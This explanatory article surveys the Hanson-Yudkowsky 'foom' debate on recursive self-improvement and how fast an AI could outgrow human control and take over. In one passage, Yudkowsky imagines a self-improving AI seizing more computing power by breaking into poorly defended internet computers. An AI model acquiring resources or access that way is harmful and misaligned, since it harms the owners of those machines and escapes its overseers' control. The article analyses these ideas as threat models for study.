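# The AI foom debate: Yudkowsky and Hanson on recursive self-improvement and rapid takeoff

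## What foom means and how the debate began

The AI foom debate is about how quickly machines could go from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it, and whether a single machine could do so alone. It began in 2008 as an exchange of blog posts between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They disagreed about whether one project's AI, starting out about as able as a person, could improve its own design and get so far ahead of everybody else within days or weeks that nobody could resist it. Yudkowsky thought this was a real possibility, because each improvement would also improve the process that makes improvements. Hanson thought it very unlikely, because he believed capability comes mostly from many small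 pieces of knowledge spread across an economy.

"Foom" imitates a sound and is not an acronym. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that also hosts many of Yudkowsky's posts, explains it as shorthand for a "hard takeoff intelligence explosion". The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), the book of the same name that collects the exchange, describes it as AIs improving their own capabilities "very quickly". People usually also mean that the AI becomes capable of taking over the world, not just of very good engineering, and that the growth is local, with one project or system outgrowing all the others. Speed, extent and locality are separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject another.

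In work from 2008 that Yudkowsky quotes in the debate, Hanson himself expected the next great change in economic growth to take a few years at most and to leave an economy that doubles every week to every month. The world economy now takes about two decades to double. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing uses of the term, therefore warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow growth. He rejected the idea that one project would capture the growth.

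In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky concerned the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 per cent and said that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". The second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. Both figures are for all three claims being true together and the AI being hand-coded, so someone could give a low figure and still think a fast or far-reaching change likely by some other path.

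"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff takes days or weeks and a soft one years or decades, although some writers also require a hard takeoff to be local. To avoid this ambiguity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by their duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He measures from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

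Some takeoffs are hard to place on the scale. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) describes Yudkowsky's scenario as running its course "within perhaps weeks or even hours", but a takeoff of three weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories. It is also unclear when a takeoff starts, since a program may beat people at some tasks years before it matches them at others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for deciding that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

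### Good's argument

The reasoning behind foom goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), who stated it in a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and named the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps in *The Singularity*. With those steps included, the argument runs as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
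2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that people can design.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That successor is a better designer again, so it can improve on its own design in turn, and the sequence leaves human intelligence far behind.

The fifth step is the problem. If a more intelligent designer always produces a more intelligent design, the sequence keeps rising, but it may not rise far. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that sequence is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. If each generation instead adds a full 10 per cent, fifty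 generations multiply the starting level more than a hundredfold. Good's conclusion needs something like the second pattern. He assumed without argument that gains in intelligence carry over undiminished into gains in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

Sceptics have looked for signs of such a failure in the history of computing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody thinks that computers became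 33 million times more intelligent. This counts against any simple link between computing power and intelligence. It bears less directly on Good's argument, which is about the abilities of better designers rather than the effects of more powerful hardware.

Good's argument also gives no timescale. Its five steps would be the same whether each generation took an afternoon or thirty years. Yudkowsky had offered a timetable in 1996, while still a teenager. He reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years of engineers' work. Once AIs as able as people do the engineering, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is in theory infinite. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of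 Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the other way round.

By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the timetable. His 1996 page was labelled "obsolete", and in the debate he called his old reliance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, "silly". He now expected the explosion to come more from better software than from faster hardware. The claim of days or weeks therefore needed a new argument, and much of his exchange with Hanson was about whether he had found one.

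### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term, and plausibly with inventing it, in writings of 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. He was specifically describing a program that understands its own workings and redesigns itself "right down to the level of machine code".

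The term has since spread well beyond that. Cunningham and colleagues find that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That would include almost every technology in human history, even hammers, which help to make better hammers. Favaro and Clark, by contrast, reserved it in 2026 for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others require a feedback loop that speeds up progress, whether or not people still take part. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, describes a continuum. At one end the entire world works to improve a system, and at the other a single system improves only itself, with almost no outside help.

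This looseness causes confusion. A laboratory whose AI helps its researchers write code is reporting recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, which is compatible with everything Hanson believed. Even full automation of AI research would not settle the debate. Cunningham and colleagues note that it need not lead to an explosion if good ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They therefore set the term aside and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the strict mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, which is more than Good claimed.

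Yudkowsky based his 2008 case for a hard takeoff on self-improvement, but he later suggested that one could happen without it, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

### AI as it stood in 2008

Both men were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI research only after 2012. In November 2008, Hanson listed only two feasible routes to machine intelligence.

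One route to machine intelligence was direct hand-coding, in which programmers write a mind out of "a few big and lots of little insights". The other was whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain. Chalmers, following a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Building one would require good scans, good models of brain cells and a great deal of computing power, but no theory of how intelligence works. Yudkowsky thought hand-coding would probably come first, while Hanson thought emulation was more likely to, in roughly two to six decades. Hanson's reason was that most veteran AI researchers believed hand-coding was many decades from success.

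Whether AI is hand-coded or emulates a brain matters to foom, because a clever enough hand-coded program could read and rewrite its own source code, while an emulation begins as a copy of a brain that no one designed and no one, including the emulation, fully understands.

Present-day language models fit neither description well. Engineers write a fairly short training program, and training sets the billions of numbers that hold most of the finished model's ability. The idea of an AI rewriting its own source code applies only loosely to such a system. In 1965, Good came closer when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

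Yudkowsky had no working system to examine, so he used a concept general enough to cover minds of any construction. He defined an optimisation process as anything that reliably finds rare good designs in a large space of possible ones. If you rearrange the parts of a car, or its atoms, at random, you will almost certainly not get anything that travels, even a wheeled cart. A car is therefore an extremely improbable arrangement of matter, and the more powerful an optimisation process is, the more improbable the arrangements it can produce. Natural selection produces them blindly, with efficient replication as the target, while human engineers produce them by thought. The concept allowed Yudkowsky to treat evolution, human beings and a future AI as successive optimisation processes in one history. Hanson objected that such abstractions were Yudkowsky's own and that other analysts had not yet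 adopted them much or tried them out on many different events. He preferred the abstractions used by economists who study growth.

### The course of the exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky already knew each other's views, because both wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about reasoning, and they had discussed the subject at a conference in Oxford. From the outset they differed over what would count as a test of Yudkowsky's theory. At Oxford, Hanson proposed checking whether it fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky recalled in the debate that this surprised him, because it "had never occurred" to him that his view of optimisation ought to yield quantitative predictions. He thought it could support only loose, qualitative ones, such as that progress should speed up at a certain point.

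Hanson set out his reading of economic history in posts of June 2008. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", which he described as a down payment on a fuller statement. The main series opened on 12 November with Hanson's story of UberTool, an imaginary company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better versions of the same tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. What, he asked, would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance? A week later, having failed to draw a compact statement of the case for foom from Yudkowsky, he wrote one for him under the title "AI Go Foom". It ended with a single computer that goes "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that his thesis had a rather different form, and spent much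 of the following month setting it out. (The book prints 10 November above "AI Go Foom", which cannot be right, since the post quotes another of 18 November.)

Yudkowsky and Hanson exchanged posts through December. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on brain emulation, one of them on whether emulations could bring about a hard takeoff, and James Miller contributed one, "Billion Dollar Bots". A fair number of the later posts deal with disagreement itself. Häggström explains this by noting that Yudkowsky and Hanson both knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates cannot go on disagreeing. Each therefore had to take the other's continued disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was reasoning badly. Häggström doubts that the theorem applies, because nobody can say which starting assumptions a rational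 person ought to have.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013, MIRI published their collected posts with a transcript of the debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the report, restates his case more systematically. MIRI employed Yudkowsky, but Häggström, who leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky's side, found Sotala's summary fair to both. According to LessWrong, Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014.

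## Yudkowsky's case for a rapid takeoff

Yudkowsky begins his argument by interpreting history since the origin of life as a series of optimisation processes. In each, he distinguishes the object level, the things that the process improves, from the meta level, the process itself. Before there were people, the object level included dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. The meta level was natural selection, which works through mutation, recombination and reproduction and is immensely simpler than a cat.

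Animal brains also find good designs, but for a long time this made little difference. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains were the first to produce a very wide range of things and to pass on their skills through language and writing. Design then became much faster. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

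Within each era, however, the meta level hardly changed. Genes do not usually improve natural selection. Yudkowsky names cells, DNA and sexual recombination as exceptions, and says that any clever programmer would think of ideas like these within ten minutes (Hanson and Yudkowsky). These exceptions had such large effects that biologists divide the history of life by them. Writing and science similarly improved human thought, but they did not change the brain. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start thinking in accordance with it, for example.

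Yudkowsky calls this unchanging layer the "protected" level. Progress still sped up because one discovery opens the way to others, but the search mechanism stayed the same. He compares this process to someone jumping from island to island, always on the same legs, and reaching better and better islands because good ones tend to lie near better ones.

Hanson tested this account against the fossil record. If the meta level matters most, the largest jumps in growth should come with a new optimisation process, such as human culture, and the next largest with improvements to an existing one, such as cells and sex. He used a list of the five main events in the record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, filamentous microbes at 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. By his count, perhaps two of the five were improvements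 to an existing process and none was a new one, while the beginnings of human culture barely show by comparison.

Hanson granted that the fossil record is poor. Fossils also record bodies, while Yudkowsky's theory is about how improbable a design is, which nobody has measured over geological time. Fossils are therefore weak evidence against the theory, but without such measurements there is also little numerical evidence for it.

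### Folding the graph

In Yudkowsky's view, an AI able to redesign itself would eliminate the protected level, because it could change every part of itself that does the designing. Its machine code might stay fixed at first, and the laws of physics would stay fixed permanently, but neither does any designing.

He later gave a more concrete version. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge using knowledge about gravity, which people gained through methods such as experiment. The engineer's brain circuits make use of those methods, and natural selection shaped the circuits. The engineer can change the bridge, add to the knowledge and perhaps improve the methods, but cannot change the circuits. Now suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. It can install the better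 version and do all its later work with an improved memory, including its next redesign.

Yudkowsky describes recursive self-improvement as folding a graph in on itself. The graph plots the quality of the resulting designs against the total optimisation power spent on a problem. If natural selection or human brains supply that power at a steady rate, the curve keeps its shape when time replaces power on the horizontal axis. In a self-improving AI, the quality of the design determines how fast new optimisation power arrives, so the AI moves along the curve faster as it climbs.

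He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, and reaches $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the total grows at a rate proportional to its current size, dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt).

Reinvestment changes the shape of growth, but its speed also depends on the rate of return, m. At 3 per cent a year, money takes about 23 years to double even if the owner reinvests every penny. Self-improvement therefore does not produce a takeoff of weeks unless the returns are also high or quick. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He used them to explain why he would not extrapolate from past growth curves, since the future "contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

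Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month or so because he thought the figure should depend heavily on what caused the change. If the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. For an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code, he saw no reason why growth should be as slow as one doubling a month. Hanson replied that he had never claimed the rate would be the same for every invention, and that his figure was an overall estimate made without knowing which invention would come next.

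### Where sudden jumps could come from

In late November 2008, Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect jumps in ability. He called them cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, explains the first three.

In a cascade, one advance makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then records of debts, then writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives on a single subject. Yudkowsky thought this specialization mattered more than population growth, since a hundred times as many people would hardly have produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He suspected that human intelligence also evolved through a cascade. But he conceded that it seems very difficult to predict which advances will lead to others.

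A cycle is a process whose output feeds back into the same process. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. The reaction grows by itself if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1, unless something keeps feeding it. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before the last stage, Fermi announced that it would not level off again. The radiation then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of more than 16,000-fold. The reaction grew this way with k at 1.0006, and would have died away if k had been 0.9994.

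For AI, the corresponding number would be how many further improvements each improvement sets off. The reactor shows that a tiny change in such a number can have an enormous effect, but not that an AI's number would ever exceed 1. One reader objected under the post that Fermi had a powerful theory that let him predict when the pile would start, while Yudkowsky had nothing similar for AI. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Every fission is alike, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

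Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Evolution sometimes produces something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, can make a far wider range of them than cells needed when ribosomes first evolved. Yudkowsky expected programmers with an insight into intelligence to gain a sudden lead over those without it. He expected an even larger jump, the real foom, once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

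Yudkowsky said that recursion, the loop of self-improvement itself, is not enough on its own, and gave two examples in which the gains run out. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can process its own code. Suppose this makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a few more savings. The total gain then goes from 20 per cent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25, because each gain is a fifth of the one before (in the reactor analogy, k is 0.2).

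The other example, EURISKO, was a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules and themselves. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and arrived at the more useful rule of investigating cases close to the extremes. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it came to a halt even with Lenat weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because EURISKO lacked insight and made its changes either blindly or by simple procedures. This is plausible, but it means the most self-modifying program he knew of supported his theory only in that it failed in a way the theory allowed.

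Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean methods that people today cannot imagine. Someone in Victorian England predicting the future might have thought of flying machines but not of nanotechnology, the building of machines out of individual molecules. A mind smarter than ours, looking for quick ways to improve itself, might likewise find some that we would never consider. Unknown obstacles could also slow it down, but he does not treat the two possibilities as equal, because an intelligent searcher picks out the surprises that help and tries to get around those that do not. This is a reason to expect some help from the unknown, but it does not show how much to expect.

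Yudkowsky identified unused computing power as another source of jumps. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into badly defended computers on the internet. Even if its methods were so poor that this made it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years. Each later improvement would also take effect across all the new hardware. Yudkowsky compared the brains of our ancestors, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

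The size of the jump this allows depends on how much hardware the AI already uses. An AI running on a thousand processors has far more room to expand than one that already needs a large share of the world's best chips.

Yudkowsky also thought that AI could make better use of computers' speed. A neuron fires at most a hundred or so times a second, so the brain can do no more than about a hundred steps in sequence in that time. A processor in 2008 could do two billion. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once, but he suspected that most of this parallel work only compensated for slow neurons, and that a medium-sized cluster of computers could think well with less computing power than the brain. Deep learning has not supported this so far, since its successes have relied on chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

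### The answer to diminishing returns

Like Good's argument, Yudkowsky's is open to the objection that each gain may be smaller than the last. If every equal step up took exponentially more work, even a very clever AI would soon stall. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. In 2008 he pointed out that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Homo habilis*. If evolution, which works through small random changes without foresight, did not stall on the way to human intelligence, he argued, a designer that understood what it was doing should not stall either.

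Equal steps in intelligence are hard to define because no agreed unit applies to extinct species, and the comparison depends on which species are chosen. In 2013, Yudkowsky used the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* instead of the one from *Homo habilis*. A factor of ten would probably be detectable with either choice, but a factor of two or three might not be.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that selection for intelligence might have grown stronger over the last few million years, perhaps because people began to choose cleverer mates. By 2013 he thought it probably had. If so, a steady pace of improvement could hide diminishing returns, because each step would have taken more selection than the one before. His partial reply was that evolution can apply only so much selection pressure, since an animal that breeds successfully because of one trait leaves less room for selection on the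 others. The pressure therefore could not have kept rising exponentially to match an exponentially rising difficulty. After a longer analysis, he returned to roughly his original conclusion.

The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve will live on a planet where it did, so its evolution will look easy to them. Yudkowsky lists this among the things an estimate would need to correct for.

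Even if the argument overcomes these problems, it covers only the difficulty evolution faced in reaching human intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that human engineers, and an AI, would almost certainly face a different difficulty than evolution did. He argues that engineers should do better than evolution, and that nobody has given a reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above the human level. He also thinks there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and many fail simple logic puzzles despite having about a hundred trillion processing elements in their brains.

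I find this argument convincing against the objection that returns fall off too steeply for any mind to get much beyond ours. It is a much weaker argument for a fast takeoff. Evolution took millions of years over the steps in question, so a takeoff of days needs separate reasons to think an AI could go through its own steps billions of times faster.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in economic terms. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more or better. These gains are its "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and the question is whether they are large enough to produce the next round of improvement and the one after that. He sets out three possible answers, using the reactor's k as a metaphor.

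If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI gains only log(w) from an amount of work w, and adds that gain to its next effort. With w at 1,000, the first gain is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, where it stays. In this world, people might build an AI as able as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, but a million copies would achieve only slightly more than one, and employing humans would be cheaper.

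If k is just above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with clever people reinvesting their discoveries, and AIs would join them as additional clever workers. No single AI would contribute more than a tiny share of progress in computer science. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

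His own view is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and each round is short. The reactor shows why the length of a round matters. Its reaction took two minutes to double because it could not grow without the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late, as the products of fission broke down. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, because the same 1,155 or so rounds would each have been much shorter.

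Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to choose improvements it can make quickly. An investment that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. The AI would rewrite code or rent computers first and build chip factories much later. His case for a takeoff in days or weeks depends most on this step. If important improvements need long experiments or new factories, each round takes longer, and even a high k gives a slower takeoff.

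Besides evolution, Yudkowsky takes evidence for high returns from several places, including chess. A program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power to look a few moves further ahead, which seems to support the fizzle. But human players appear to improve steadily with practice. In 2008 Yudkowsky explained this by saying that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched the moves themselves, while Kasparov searched the patterns in them. On this account, a better algorithm can escape returns that look fixed. The 2013 report also uses Kasparov's win against "The World", a large group of players who chose their moves together, to suggest that many human minds combine badly. An AI with one very large mind might not have that problem. However, this evidence comes from a single match, and Kasparov was the best player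 in the world.

In the report, Yudkowsky also returns to Moore's law and the reasoning behind his 1996 timetable, in which the engineers run on the computers they improve. He now calls that argument "fully naive" and does not rely on it. It assumes that the engineers speed up faster than their task gets harder. A steady doubling time could mean that each doubling was equally hard, or that each was harder and the industry kept putting more people and money into it. In the second case, faster engineers would gain much less.

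Yudkowsky says that nobody understands the possible designs for minds well enough to do for AI what Fermi did for the reactor. He does not know how capable an AI must be for its improvements to keep going, although he thinks Good's requirement of a machine better than every human at everything is far too strict. He also does not claim to know when sustained self-improvement would begin, and says it could then take years, months, days or seconds to reach superintelligence. He presents the subject as an open problem and proposes that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that others can check it against history.

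That proposal is more modest than Yudkowsky's confident arguments for foom in 2008, and it gives Hanson's side something specific to dispute. Yudkowsky still thought the outcome would be either a stall or a breakthrough, with little in between, and that claim depends on the exact law of returns.

### After deep learning

Yudkowsky had expected the great jump to come when an AI understood the theory of its own design. Instead, deep learning researchers trained larger networks on more data, and the networks acquired broad abilities without redesigning themselves. In September 2021, in a written discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the view he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that events can be more extreme than the predictions one feels sure of.

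The concession also weakens part of the original case. In December 2008, one reader objected that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimised, and that most of its mind would consist of learned connections too complicated for the AI to understand. Present-day networks are built much like this. Such an AI can still work on better training methods, but it then has to train a successor, which may take far longer than editing a program.

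By 2021, Yudkowsky had separated two claims. The first is that AI ability may rise quickly without self-improvement, just because people use more computing power or train systems for longer. He thought this was possible but did not claim to know how fast ability would rise. He was much more confident in the second claim, that an AI above a certain level can improve itself the rest of the way to superintelligence.

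Yudkowsky thought the level of intelligence a mind needs to improve itself all the way to superintelligence was not very far above the human level, and possibly below it. His example was von Neumann with access to his own source code, the ability to think some things through at very high speed, and the freedom to try out altered copies of himself. Yudkowsky thought such a mind could very likely reach superintelligence, and that an AI well above von Neumann's level clearly could. He thought less gifted minds might too, especially if their parts were easier to test separately than those of a human brain, but he was less sure the further they were below von Neumann's level.

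This is a judgement about what a brilliant mind could do with unusual tools, and Yudkowsky does not measure the returns it would get. He does say that a von Neumann who could edit his own mind might proceed more cautiously than his abilities allowed, for fear of damaging what he cared about.

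## Hanson's case against it

Hanson agreed that better tools help people make better tools, but he thought this had always been so and that such loops were an ordinary cause of economic growth. He doubted that one small group could use such a loop to get ahead of everyone else combined. He therefore began with companies and inventors, and asked why an AI project should do so much better than they had.

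### The UberTool plan

The series of posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint opens with UberTool, an imaginary company that depends on a loop in which people use each type of tool to improve the next. They use A to improve B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. If the cycle is short and each link is strong, all the tools in it can improve quickly together, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

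UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that will start another storm, and it plans to spend millions on them. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it expects to keep its main improvements secret until they have made its costs low enough. The potential gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, so Hanson asked only for evidence of a tiny chance.

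Secrecy is one weakness of the plan. Hanson pointed out in 2014 that a project sharing nothing stops others from building on its work, but also gives up the income that would pay for its growth. Meanwhile, outsiders keep improving their own tools and buying each other's.

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. He thought farming set the standard too low. If an honest comparison showed that an innovation was much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect smaller effects. An investor would still have no way to tell in advance whether a project meets this standard.

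Hanson then asked why anyone who rejected UberTool should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, could do the same thing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI is both the tool and the toolmaker. Hanson thought a historical case made this difference look less important.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson knew of no one who had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan than Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly, because people would use each version to make the next. He led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In San Francisco in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with interactive text, videoconferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web later relied on.

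Long before most people, Engelbart understood that computer tools are unusually good at improving one another, and he foresaw what many of those tools would look like. But this head start on a powerful new technology was not enough for his team to pull away from the rest of the industry. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it worth asking how far an observer in the 1960s should have expected it to get.

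Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which are too many for one laboratory to produce, however good its main idea. The small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson granted that small teams have sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he could not recall a team that had done so through tools that rapidly improved one another.

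Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", and later replied with "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The title refers to a factor he had already named "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes the way it works. In his terms, a mouse and a text editor improve the object level, but they don't change the engineers' brains, which do most of the designing.

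Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the working day handling text and files, and the rest thinking. A perfect editor that reduced the first part to nothing would make the engineer only 25 per cent faster, since 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25, and no later version could do better. An AI that improved its own thinking would be working on the other four-fifths.

This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's loop stalled, so his failure is weak evidence about a machine that can do the engineers' thinking. It does not answer Hanson's point about small insights. An AI that can change any part of itself still has to find out which changes would help, and Hanson had argued in June 2008 that being able to rewrite oneself need not bring the wisdom to do it usefully. If better thinking also depends on thousands of separate discoveries, the AI has to make them or get them from people. Hanson said he was not sure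 he understood "recursivity", and he did not see why past success should help an AI make further progress more than it helps a human team with good tools.

### Growth modes

Hanson based his forecast on the long history of economic growth. He divided it into growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, separated by rare, sudden changes. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought the last three had raised growth rates by similar factors.

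If the pattern holds, the world may already be overdue for another change, and would be well overdue in a century. Hanson used this pattern to forecast an economy that doubles every week to every month. He later put the present doubling time at about fifteen years, so growth would become 180 to 780 times faster. An economy that doubles every month is more than 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson later made the forecast less extreme. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply on LessWrong, quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". If it doubled every three months, it would still grow sixteenfold in a year.

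The same passage in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives Hanson's reason for trusting the steady pace within each era, which is that a typical innovation is too small to move the world economy much. The rare exceptions begin a new growth mode, and there are too few of them to support a precise forecast. Hanson knew this, and when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, he put the chance of that at a quarter to a half.

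Hanson thought whole brain emulation was the most likely cause of the next growth mode. Once a software copy of a skilled worker exists, making another takes only more hardware, so the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make computers. Many firms could own such workers and trade with one another, so the growth would occur across an economy rather than in one machine. Farming and industry had also spread their gains more evenly than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions.

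Hanson allowed one exception, brain emulation, to his doubts about sudden gains. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last step in developing one could release a great deal of value at once. In 2014, he called this a plausible story of a sudden jump, although he described it as moving ability from people to machines, not creating new ability. In his guest posts during the debate, Shulman argued that emulations could lead to a hard takeoff.

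### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if most of it comes in a few large advances, and he thinks the case for a local takeoff depends on AI progress being unusually lumpy. Large advances give a small team a real chance of gaining a large lead. In an invented example, a team has 1 per cent of the world's AI researchers, and getting from human-level AI to something far better takes 1,000 equally valuable discoveries. If luck is spread evenly, the team will make about ten of them, and almost certainly fewer than thirty. If the same progress takes only five discoveries, the team has about a 5 per cent chance of making at least one, which would give it at least a fifth of the total progress.

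Hanson cites two kinds of evidence that lumps of this size are rare. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that studies of innovation show mostly "lots of little things" with an occasional bigger one, and that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field.

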